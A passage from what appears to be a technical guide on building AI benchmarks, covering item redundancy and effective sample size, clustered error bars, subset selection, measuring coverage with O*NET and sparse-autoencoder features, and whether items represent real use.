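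Ailem and colleagues also looked for the cause of these similarities in results. Only on CNN/Daily Mail did items with similar text tend to get similar results, as stories about the economy did. On ANLI, similarity in text was not significantly related to similarity in results. But ANLI also records why the human writer thought a model had failed, and items with similar explanations did tend to get similar results. One writer noted that the system "did not add up the losses from both sets", and another that "the model might not know math". Models can fail items like these together, even when the subjects and wording differ, because they all need arithmetic. An embedding of the question alone would probably miss this shared requirement.

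Ailem and colleagues tested how much rankings depend on the mix of items. They grouped items with similar patterns into clusters and recalculated the scores in three ways: using only one representative item per cluster, giving more weight to items far from their cluster's representative, and giving more weight to items close to it. Some models moved by as many as 5 places in rankings of up to 14 models. Only the first method stops large clusters from dominating, because the other two keep each cluster's total weight proportional to its size. But the first method also makes the test much smaller, so some of the movement could be noise.

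They then drew 100,000 sets of random weights. On ANLI, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, a model's performance could change by up to 10%, while on CNN/Daily Mail it changed by at most 3%. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the draws.

These shifts are weak evidence about redundancy. Drawing weights this way is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for estimating sampling error. For a model that scores 70% on 1,200 unrelated items, the reweighted scores would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and 100,000 of them would cover a range of 11 or 12 points. A 10% shift is therefore about what a benchmark of this size would produce even if its items were unrelated, and the swaps at the top of ANLI show that the two leaders were practically tied. The rank changes under the cluster-based schemes are better evidence that the mix of items matters, but they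 don't show which mix is right. That depends on how people will use the model.

### How many independent items a test is worth

Redundancy makes a score less precise than the number of items suggests. Suppose a test has *n* items in groups of *m*. Each result has variance *σ*², two results in the same group have correlation *ρ*, and results in different groups are uncorrelated. The variance of the average score is 1/*n*² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are *n* variances of *σ*². Each item also has *m* − 1 partners in its group, which gives *n*(*m* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*². The total is

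Var = (*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The variance for *n*′ independent items would be *σ*²/*n*′. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The denominator is called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, credits it to Kish, who worked on survey sampling.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items in 100 groups of 10, with *ρ* = 0.5 within each group. A model with 70% accuracy that passes one item in a group then has an 85% chance of passing another, compared with 35% if it fails the first. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 182 items, and the standard error is 3.4 points instead of the 1.4 expected from 1,000 independent items. Writing more items for the same groups would barely help. With 100 items per group, the test would have 10,000 items but an effective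 sample size of only 198, and adding more could never raise it above 200 (the number of groups divided by *ρ*). Doubling the number of groups of 10 would double the effective sample size to 364.

Even weak correlations matter when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to tests that try to provoke harmful answers, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per group and *ρ* = 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

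That paper uses the mean group size for *m*, which overstates the effective sample size if the groups are unequal. The repetitive set at the support desk has 70, 25 and 5 copies of three messages, so *ρ* is 1 and the mean group size is 33.3, which gives an effective sample size of 3. But most of the items are in the largest group. Averaging group size over items instead of over groups gives (70² + 25² + 5²)/100 = 55.5, which reduces the effective sample size to 1.8. The formula for the effective number of topics, 1/Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*², gives the same result, because the two calculations are equivalent when the items within each group are perfectly correlated.

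A builder who knows the groups can compute a clustered standard error from the results without estimating *ρ*. The builder subtracts the average score from each result, adds up the differences within each group, squares each group's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by *n*. The differences within a group accumulate if a model passes or fails every item, and partly cancel if it passes some and fails others. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this method for reading tests such as DROP and SQuAD, which ask several questions about each passage, and for MGSM, which contains the same questions in many languages. He describes it as a "sliding scale" between treating every item as independent and treating each group as a single observation.

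The method tends to underestimate the error when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several ways of calculating confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks with grouped questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that explicitly modelled the groups contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. A benchmark of 500 questions on 20 passages may therefore need such a model, because it has only 20 groups.

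### Related tasks on a current leaderboard

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 items are software issues from 12 GitHub repositories. A system passes an item if it resolves the issue. The paper's February 2026 snapshot includes 173 systems, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. Every system had the same result on 28 of the items, so those items don't affect the ranking.

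The highest score on a leaderboard tends to overstate the winner's ability, because luck helps decide who comes first. Xu and colleagues estimated the overstatement by repeatedly drawing 268 tasks with replacement from the full set of 500 and ranking the systems again on each sample. They calculated the average difference between the winner's score on each sample and its score on all 500 tasks, then scaled it down to suit the full test. They also recorded the range of ranks that each system plausibly held, and put systems in the same tier if their ranges all shared a rank.

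This procedure treats the tasks as independent. To check whether that matters, they compared it with two alternatives that take the repositories into account.

| Resampling method | Assumption about tasks | Overstatement of the top score | Systems in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All tasks are independent | 1.12 points | 13 |
| Stratified | The mix of repositories is fixed | 1.20 points | 12 |
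| Clustered | Results within a repository shift together | 1.16 points | 4 |

Clustering hardly changes the overstatement, but it shrinks the leading tier from 13 systems to 4. The smaller tier seems to imply more certainty about the ranking, although related items should reduce certainty. This may be partly because the methods use different amounts of noise. The pooled method ranks systems on 268 tasks, which makes scores about 1.4 times as noisy as on 500, while the clustered method adds noise on the scale of the full test. The 12 repositories are also far fewer than the roughly 50 groups that clustered methods need. Xu and colleagues call the clustered version a stress test, and the small tier is not good evidence that only four systems are in contention.

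Related items can affect comparisons between systems less than they affect individual scores. If one repository's issues are hard for every system, including more of them lowers all the scores but leaves the differences between systems roughly the same. Related items distort a ranking when they favour particular systems.

Clustering had a larger effect on Tau2 Telecom, a test of seven models on 114 customer-service scenarios. When the researchers grouped the scenarios into three kinds of issue, the estimated overstatement rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, and the leading model came first in 75.5% of resamples, down from 94.3%. Three groups are too few for an accurate estimate, but both changes are in the direction one would expect if models pass or fail all the scenarios of a given kind together.

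### Why a small subset can stand in for the whole

If many items are redundant, a builder can leave most of them out. Wang and colleagues did this in EssenceBench. After removing similar items, their program starts with random subsets, combines and alters the best of them, and keeps those that best predict models' scores on the full benchmark. A curve fitted to other models' results converts a subset score into a predicted full score. With 50 items from MMLU, the typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 for 50 random items. With 500 items, it was 0.6, compared with 1.2 for 500 random items.

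Random subsets do fairly well because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size, not on the size of the collection it comes from. Careful selection also works because models that do well on one part of a benchmark usually do well on the rest. A few dozen well-chosen items can therefore be enough to estimate a model's general ability, and the fitted curve then predicts its results on the other items.

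A subset can also preserve the ranking without reproducing the scores. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang et al., 2026) reduced 15 benchmarks to about 35% of their items, favoring items that separate models widely and on which a larger model rarely fails while a smaller one from the same family succeeds. The ranking of 14 models stayed close to the original, with a Kendall correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean the same order). The scores changed a great deal because the selected items widen the gap between strong and weak models. For example, Qwen3-32B's average mathematics score rose from 63.5% to 97.1%.

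Random subsets reached an average correlation of 0.91 in the same study, so careful selection added little to the agreement in rank. Ranking the models was also fairly easy, since they had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and many were far apart in ability. Qian and colleagues checked the method on three models they had not used to choose the items, but these were base Qwen2.5 models, and they had used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models to choose the items.

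Neither method compares the subset with the target domain. The goal is to match the full benchmark, so even a successful subset leaves out whatever the benchmark leaves out. For example, thirty messages from the support desk's billing set could predict a model's score on all hundred, but they wouldn't show how well it handles cancellations.

A subset can lose topics that the full benchmark covers. Suppose the desk has tested many models on the equal set, and each was equally good at billing, faults and cancellations. Scores on the billing items alone then predict the total perfectly, so a program could discard the other two topics without any apparent loss. The desk then tests the two models from the earlier example. Model A resolves 90% of billing requests, so the subset predicts 90% on the equal set, where its expected score is 70%. For model B, the prediction is 60% and the expected score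 is 80%. The subset therefore ranks A above B, the reverse of their expected order on the equal set.

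## Measuring how much of a subject a benchmark covers

Scores on a small subset of a benchmark can predict scores on the full benchmark well, even though the subset has all the same gaps. To find those gaps, a builder needs a list of the target domain's parts that isn't derived from the benchmark's items. If the builder clustered the items and used the clusters as the list, coverage would always be 100%, because every cluster contains at least one item.

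### From a list of parts to a percentage

Measuring coverage takes four steps:

1. Choose a list of the domain's parts, or a tree in which broad parts divide into narrower ones. The support desk could list billing, faults and cancellations, then divide billing into double charges, late fees, refunds and so on.
2. Assign each item to the part or parts it tests. A message from a customer who is cancelling over a double charge tests two topics.
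3. Have people check a sample of the assignments.
4. Count the parts that have at least one item.

If the list has *K* parts and *n<sub>k</sub>* items test part *k*, plain coverage is

*C* = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*n<sub>k</sub>* ≥ 1],

where the bracket is 1 if part *k* has at least one item and 0 if it has none. This treats every part as equally important. If some matter more, the builder can give each part a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*:

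*C<sub>w</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* [*n<sub>k</sub>* ≥ 1] / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>*.

Suppose the desk's test set has billing and fault messages but no cancellations. Its plain coverage is two of three topics, or 67%. Weighted by each topic's share of real requests, coverage is 95%, and the gap looks trivial. But if a mishandled cancellation costs the company ten times as much as any other mistake, the weight for cancellations rises from 5 to 50, while billing and faults stay at 70 and 25. Coverage is then 95/145, or 66%.

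How finely the subject is divided matters even more. A benchmark with 10 items on each of a domain's 10 topics covers 100% of the topics, but if each topic has 10 subtopics and its items all come from two of them, the benchmark covers only 20% of the subtopics. Some drop is normal at a finer level, because 100 items drawn at random from 100 equally common subtopics would miss about 37 of them (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37), leaving coverage at 63%. Coverage of 20% therefore suggests a narrow choice of items.

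*BenchBrowser* searched 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. In a search for tests of writing a Python function, a language model judged 87% of the retrieved items relevant, compared with 10% for Go, another programming language. A list with a single entry for code generation would hide this difference. These percentages are shares of search results, so they show that Go items are scarce but not how many exist.

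Both formulas count a part as covered if it has any items, so one item counts as much as a thousand. A set with 98 billing messages, one fault and one cancellation covers all the desk's topics, but a single attempt at a cancellation gives almost no information about how a model handles them. Weighting the parts doesn't solve this. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI agents on 16 tasks that called for five skills, such as data analysis, writing and design. It weighted occupations by the number of people they employ, and found that the tasks covered between 70.1% and 95.2% of employment in the occupations that use each skill. But each skill had only about three tasks, and the design tasks included a company's landing page and a project logo. Benchmark builders can guard against this by requiring several items per part, or by publishing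 the counts alongside the percentage.

### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of this procedure to AI agents. It includes 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. In each benchmark, a system acts over several steps in an environment such as a web browser, and at least some of the tasks resemble real work.

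Their lists come from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The domain tree starts with 23 job families, such as Legal and Management, and divides them into occupations and then task descriptions. It includes 743 occupations and 5,806 task descriptions that involve computer use. The skill tree has 4 categories of work activity, 9 groups and 41 specific activities, such as "Getting Information". A "skill" here is something people do at work, not an ability such as active learning, which O\*NET lists separately.

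GPT-5 read each task's instructions along with the trees and listed every branch that applied. To save money, the researchers gave it only 10,288 of the tasks. They drew tasks from the large benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage.

Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. Skill coverage is higher partly because a single task from one occupation can involve several activities. Many activities can also be done either digitally or physically, so a desktop task can count as covering an activity even if its physical forms are untested.

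The number of tasks is a poor guide to coverage. GDPval, which requires work products such as documents and spreadsheets, has about a tenth as many tasks as SWE-bench but covers more than three times as many job families. WebShop, a set of online shopping tasks, has far more tasks than either but covers the least of the three.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks analysed | Job families reached | Work activities reached |
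|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 220 | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 24 of 41 (58.5%) |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 300 | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 7 of 41 (17.1%) |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 300 | 2 of 23 (8.7%) | 5 of 41 (12.2%) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 10,288 | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |

SWE-bench's low coverage figure is acceptable for a test of software engineering, but it becomes a problem when someone treats a model's score as evidence about office work in general.

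The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages, which also show the level at which the researchers measured coverage. Their formula refers to complete paths from the top of the tree to the bottom, which for domains would mean counting the 5,806 task descriptions. However, every domain percentage they report is a multiple of 1/23, so they must have counted the 23 job families, the broadest level. To cover 47.8% of the task descriptions, GDPval's 220 tasks would have to match about 2,775 of them. GDPval's designers drew its tasks from 44 occupations. If the tasks match only those, GDPval covers nearly half of the job families but about 6% of the 743 occupations.

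Most of the skill figures are multiples of 1/41, but TravelPlanner's 44.4%, DeepPlanning's 33.3% and Behavior-1K's 22.2% equal 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, so they seem to be shares of the nine broader groups rather than of the 41 activities. TravelPlanner could therefore cover as few as four activities, or under 10%, even though its figure is slightly higher than the 43.9% for WebArena, a web-navigation benchmark that covers 18 activities.

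Even the job families that count as covered can have very few tasks. The researchers had another language model label O\*NET's task descriptions as digital or physical, and found three families that were mostly digital but rarely tested.

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and Engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
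| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column gives shares of 19,179 examples. GPT-5 received only 10,288 tasks, so that total presumably counts a task once for every family it belongs to. Legal's share is about 58 examples, yet Legal adds as much to the 56.5% as the computing and mathematical family, where the tasks are concentrated. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues think developers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to verify.

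### How far to trust the assignments

The paper gives two different accounts of how people checked the model's domain and skill assignments. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, and their agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. The reviewers graded the model's assignments rather than making their own, which tends to raise agreement.

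High agreement on individual tasks is also weak evidence about coverage, because one wrong assignment can make an untested part count as covered. If GPT-5 wrongly assigned just one task in 10,000 to a job family, that family would have a 64% chance of counting as covered after 10,288 tasks, even if none of them tested it. Checking every task assigned to the parts with the fewest tasks would be more useful.

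Sampling could instead make the measured coverage too low, because the tasks that GPT-5 never read might cover more parts of the subject. The researchers tested their stopping rule by reshuffling the sampled tasks and got stable results. But that test can't show what the unsampled tasks contain, such as the other 16,533 in WorkArena.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) assigned 452 published benchmarks to the same 41 activities to help banks compare models. It assigned activities to each benchmark as a whole, based on what the benchmark mainly measures, rather than to each item. Together the benchmarks covered only 24 activities, the same number that GDPval alone covers when GPT-5 assigns its tasks one at a time. Hudson describes the remaining 17 as physical and managerial activities, such as operating vehicles, staffing and resolving conflicts.

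The two studies used different collections, so some of the difference may be real. But assigning whole benchmarks ignores what only a minority of the items test, while assigning single tasks can count activities that are incidental to those tasks. A reader needs to know the assignment rule to tell whether 24 of 41 reflects low coverage or a strict rule.

Neither method checks whether the scoring depends on the activity. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, in which a model must write a script that uploads a file of user records. The paper classes the task partly as record-keeping. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts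 that passed all six tests. One uploaded five dummy users, another uploaded only the first row and the third scrambled all the email addresses. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a model could alter the source data and still pass every test. Anyone classifying these tasks by their instructions would count record-keeping as covered, although the score barely depends on keeping the records correct.

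Some researchers calculate coverage separately for each occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses a more detailed level of O\*NET and counts how many of an occupation's relevant activities are covered by a set of business cases. The cases cover 10 of 19 activities for risk analysts, which counts as medium coverage, and 2 of 2 for compensation analysts, which counts as high. The fractions are more informative than the labels, because the "high" rating is based on only two activities.

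### Coverage measured inside a model

O\*NET describes human work, and someone has to match test items to it. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) instead took their list of concepts from inside a language model. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one idea. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network that rebuilds the activations from a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. This restriction encourages each feature to respond to one recognisable thing. Another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label, such as "Mathematical addition operator in calculations".

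The features serve as the list of parts, and their activations replace the manual assignment of items. Let *s<sub>ci</sub>* be the average activation of feature *c* per token in item *i*. Averaging over tokens stops long items from dominating. The coverage of feature *c* in a benchmark with *K* features in its list is

*χ<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s<sub>ci</sub>* / [(1/*K*) Σ<sub>*c*′</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*c*′*i*</sub>].

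A value of 1 means the benchmark activates this feature as much as it activates the average feature. For a suite of benchmarks, the researchers average *χ<sub>c</sub>* over all of them and call a feature missing if the result is below *e*<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.007.

This score measures relative emphasis, so adding items to a benchmark can make a feature count as "missing", even though adding items can never reduce plain coverage. Suppose a feature scores 0.01 on a benchmark, and the builder adds items on other subjects that double the average feature's total activation. The feature's score falls to 0.005, below the threshold, although the benchmark still contains every item that activates it.

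Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, using the features of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. Together, the benchmarks missed 314 features, about 1% of the list. According to their labels, one of these features concerns an assistant explaining what it can and can't do, and another how regulations classify things and what they require. Each benchmark alone missed far more, and all but one missed at least 30% of the features. Large gaps are to be expected in a single benchmark, because a mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to activate most of a model's features. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of the features to be relevant, depending on the benchmark. A builder interested in one benchmark should look only at the relevant features, and so needs to trust the language model's judgement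 too.

Some features may be missing because the researchers measured activations on the benchmark's inputs, not on answers. A feature for an assistant explaining its limitations would mostly be active in answers, and a question can test whether a model admits its limits without containing such an explanation. The researchers included answers when they analysed Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, and a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered. So leaving out answers may not fully explain the gaps, though Chatbot Arena is a different kind of benchmark.

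Two findings based on features from another model, Qwen3-4B, are easier to verify. On SWE-bench, compilation and computer security were among the least covered subjects, and none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool. On MMLU, low scores for certain pairs of features suggested that the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis were absent, and a keyword search and manual review then found no questions on either. These cases show that the method can find real gaps, but not how many of the gaps it reports are real.

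At least one of its results looks wrong. With the features of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a feature labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" was listed as missing from the same ten benchmarks, even though two of them are mathematics tests and one of those, MATH, consists of competition problems. Either the label is wrong or the feature responds to something much narrower than the label suggests.

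Other research gives wider reasons to doubt the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites research in which only about 30% of features recurred when the same autoencoder was trained again from a different random start. It also cites a finding that random features match trained ones on tests of automatic labelling, so a plausible label is weak evidence that a feature means anything. More encouragingly, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the useful information, while the unstable ones mainly respond to rare surface patterns in text. However, features that are seldom active are more likely to fall below the threshold, so unstable features may be overrepresented in the list of missing ones.

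Bohacek and colleagues' robustness tests address only part of the concern. Dropping a random 20% of the items, repeated 100 times, hardly changed the scores, but the autoencoder stayed the same throughout. Replacing Llama's features with those of Gemma 2 2B produced similar themes but not the same features. For example, "Explaining time requirements and duration" in one list corresponded to "Dates and numeric sequences" in the other. The method is therefore more useful for suggesting gaps that a person can check than for calculating the percentage of a subject covered.

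### Whose list?

Each of these lists reflects someone's view of the domain. O\*NET describes paid work in the United States, so it omits much of what people might ask a model at home. Even within O\*NET, two trees give coverage figures of 56.5% and 85.4% for the same tasks.

Hua and colleagues made another list from O\*NET, because they found its more detailed levels too fine for consistent labelling and the organisation of its broadest level unsuitable. They excluded occupations that need little preparation, which removed about a third of the 18,796 task descriptions, and grouped the rest by what the work changes and produces. This gave 18 activities, such as analysis, inspection and teaching. A benchmark could cover all 18 without including any of the excluded work. Plain coverage also counts every activity equally, although analysis accounts for 1,732 descriptions and rule enforcement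 for 30.

Importance weights also reflect a view of the domain. GDPval's designers chose work for its economic value. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from a survey that asked more than 1,500 workers which of their duties they would like to hand over to AI. It kept occupations where the average wish to delegate was high and ranked those by total wages. Both benchmarks include reporters, but the GDPval task that the paper compares with its own is to edit an article from a prepared packet of sources. Reporters in the survey wanted help checking facts, so the JobBench task is to compare water-quality records across several years. A list of occupations would mark reporters as covered by both benchmarks and would not show this difference.

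A list of concepts taken from a model's features still depends on the model's training data and on how researchers trained the autoencoder. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept the model never learned can't be identified as missing.

The usual reply is that an explicit list can be disputed and replaced. Hudson chose O\*NET because an outside body maintains it and publishes versions, so the domain can't be quietly defined to suit a particular bank. The 17 activities with no benchmarks also stay in the list, which keeps the gaps visible. Hua and colleagues accept that other purposes may need other lists.

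The objection is a good reason to reject a claim that benchmarks cover "85% of human skills", but not to do without a list. A builder who writes items without one still has a view of what matters, and other people can't inspect it. However, people can dispute a list only if they notice what it leaves out, and they may be less likely to look if it comes from an official source.

A second list, made for a different purpose, can expose some of these omissions. Both O\*NET studies found that benchmarks neglect work with other people, although the studies used different collections and assigned items in different ways. Their agreement makes the finding more credible, but it still depends on how O\*NET divides up work. The support desk's equal set covers every topic, but if all its messages are in English and some customers write in Spanish, checking the set against a list of languages would show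 that Spanish is missing. The list of topics can't show this.

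## Whether the items represent real use

The support desk could add Spanish messages to its equal set and cover every topic in both languages, but cancellations would still make up a third of the items and only 5% of real requests. Representativeness is about whether these proportions match. It is harder to check than coverage, partly because people use the word in several ways.

### What "representative" means

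In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed that governments could study part of a population instead of counting everyone, if the part was an "approximate miniature" of the whole. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the arguments that followed over whether this was possible and how to choose such a part. In 1979 William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how writers used "representative" and found nine meanings. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) relates three of these meanings to sampling methods.

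| Meaning | Method | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of selective forces | Probability sampling, in which every message has a known chance of selection | Draw a hundred messages from the log at random |
| Miniature of the population | Quota sampling, which fills a fixed share for each group | Pick any 70 billing, 25 fault and 5 cancellation messages |
| Typical or ideal cases | Purposive sampling, in which someone chooses by judgement | Ask an experienced employee for the most typical messages |

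Epidemiologists have proposed a broader definition. In *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022) call a study representative if its estimate generalises to the target population, whether because of the sampling or later calculations. The desk's equal set could meet this definition if the desk reported results by topic.

The definition of representativeness given earlier, a close match between the mix of items and the mix in the target domain, is closest to the miniature. But a miniature can be checked only on variables that someone has recorded. An employee filling the quotas for billing, faults and cancellations might pick only short, polite messages and still match the topic shares exactly. Chasalow and Levy also point out that a sample can't match the population on every variable at once. The statistician Margaret Hogg argued that only random selection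 lets a researcher reason from the variables that can be checked to those that can't. But random selection produces a match only on average, so a random sample of a hundred messages could easily contain two cancellations or eight.

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. He called a method representative if it allowed sound estimates, with a known margin of error, whichever sample was drawn. His samples didn't need to be proportional, provided the researcher knew each unit's chance of selection. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" usually needs qualification. A benchmark's builder should say which population the items represent and in what respects.

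### The frame and the sample

A sampling frame is the list or source from which someone draws items. *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) describes it as a means of access to the population and says that a probability sample is impossible without one. The desk's frame is its message log, which leaves out customers who phoned or gave up before writing. Even a perfect random sample from the log would therefore represent only the people who sent messages.

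Benchmark builders draw items from a frame in several ways. Most of the examples below are from the review *Measuring what Matters*, but the example of stratified sampling is from *StatEval* (2025), a benchmark of statistics problems.

| Sampling | How the builder chooses items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Defines a space of tasks and draws from it by chance | Informal passages from an archive of scientific papers, which a model must rewrite as academic prose |
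| Stratified | Divides the frame into groups and samples within each | 1,000 of 22,262 statistics problems, grouped by branch of statistics and academic level |
| Targeted | Defines a space of tasks and picks items from it strategically | News sources with differing opinions, which a model must combine into one account |
| Criterion | Keeps whatever meets stated rules | Recent machine learning papers that pass a filter, used to write questions about the literature |
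| Convenience | Takes what is readily available | Questions from an existing exam |

Each method can produce a good benchmark, but random and stratified sampling give the clearest basis for generalizing from the sample to the frame. Neither shows whether the frame represents real use. For example, StatEval's 1,000 problems can represent the other 21,262 whether or not the full collection resembles the work statisticians do.

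Stratified samples can also be deliberately disproportionate. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a benchmark of calls about patients' insurance plans, groups real calls by length, outcome and other features, then fills a quota for each group. When a group has too few calls, the builders fill the gap with calls from the most similar group. They describe the sample as coverage-oriented and not proportional to traffic. Every call in this part of the benchmark is real, but a model's average score on them doesn't estimate how it would do on a normal day's calls.

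### How 445 benchmarks chose their items

*Measuring what Matters* examined which methods benchmark builders use, starting with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189 papers, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, read those and kept 445. One reviewer answered a standard set of questions about each paper, and a second mapped the answers onto a simpler list of options.

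The team also had 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement across 30 categorical questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate, so small differences between the percentages below don't mean much.

| Sampling method | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |
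| Convenience | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

The review's results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%, but its recommendations give the total as 27.0%. The other figures fit 39.3% better. The last column adds up to 47.6% of benchmarks using a single method. If the remaining 52.4% each used at least two of the four methods, the shares for partial use must total at least 104.8 points. They total 110.2 points with the larger figure for convenience sampling, but only 97.9 with the smaller one. This assumes that the reviewers assigned every benchmark at least one of the four methods. It is safest to say that between a quarter and two-fifths of benchmarks relied on convenience sampling to some degree.

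Exam questions may not represent real use. AIME is an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark made from them therefore contains few awkward calculations, and a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle larger numbers, which the review names as a weakness of language models. Newer models, or models with a calculator, may not have that weakness, but the benchmark wouldn't show the improvement either. The individual questions are sound, but the exam's purpose limits the calculations they include, and a benchmark builder who checked only the topics would miss this.

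Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a question. Partly real tasks, such as shopping requests from real people on a mock website, appeared in 32.3%, and 40.7% used at least some invented tasks. The review classifies exam-style science questions separately as "representative" tasks, which 36.9% of benchmarks used. "Representative" here refers to the form of a task, not to whether the mix of tasks matches any population.

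The review covers conference papers only, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything published since 2024.

### From these items to similar ones

A builder who has sampled well may want to estimate a model's generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) reports wider error bars for this estimate than for benchmark accuracy.

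Two kinds of chance affect a score. A model may answer the same item correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, and a different sample of items could have been easier or harder. Only the first affects benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed, but both affect generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all the items that could have been sampled.

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be a model's chance of passing item *i*. Write *W* for the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), which measures inconsistency on the same item, and *B* for the variance of *p<sub>i</sub>* between items. With *n* independently drawn items and *J* attempts at each, the variances of the average score are

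benchmark accuracy: *W*/(*nJ*)

generalized accuracy: *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nJ*).

More attempts reduce only the terms that contain *J*. For example, the desk might test a model on 100 messages and find that it has a 95% chance of resolving each of 60 messages and a 20% chance of resolving each of the other 40. The model's average chance is 65%, *W* is 0.0925 and *B* is 0.135.

| Attempts per message | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
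|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 1.0 point | 3.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.7 points |

No number of repeated attempts can bring the last column below 3.7 points. For that, the desk needs more messages.

Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on 22 leading models of the time, using GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that on GPQA-Diamond the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*) gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions.

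The document also recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. On GPQA-Diamond, it produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

It can also separate *W* from *B*. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question but differed more from question to question. Repeating the table questions would therefore do less to improve an estimate of generalized accuracy, and writing new ones would do more.

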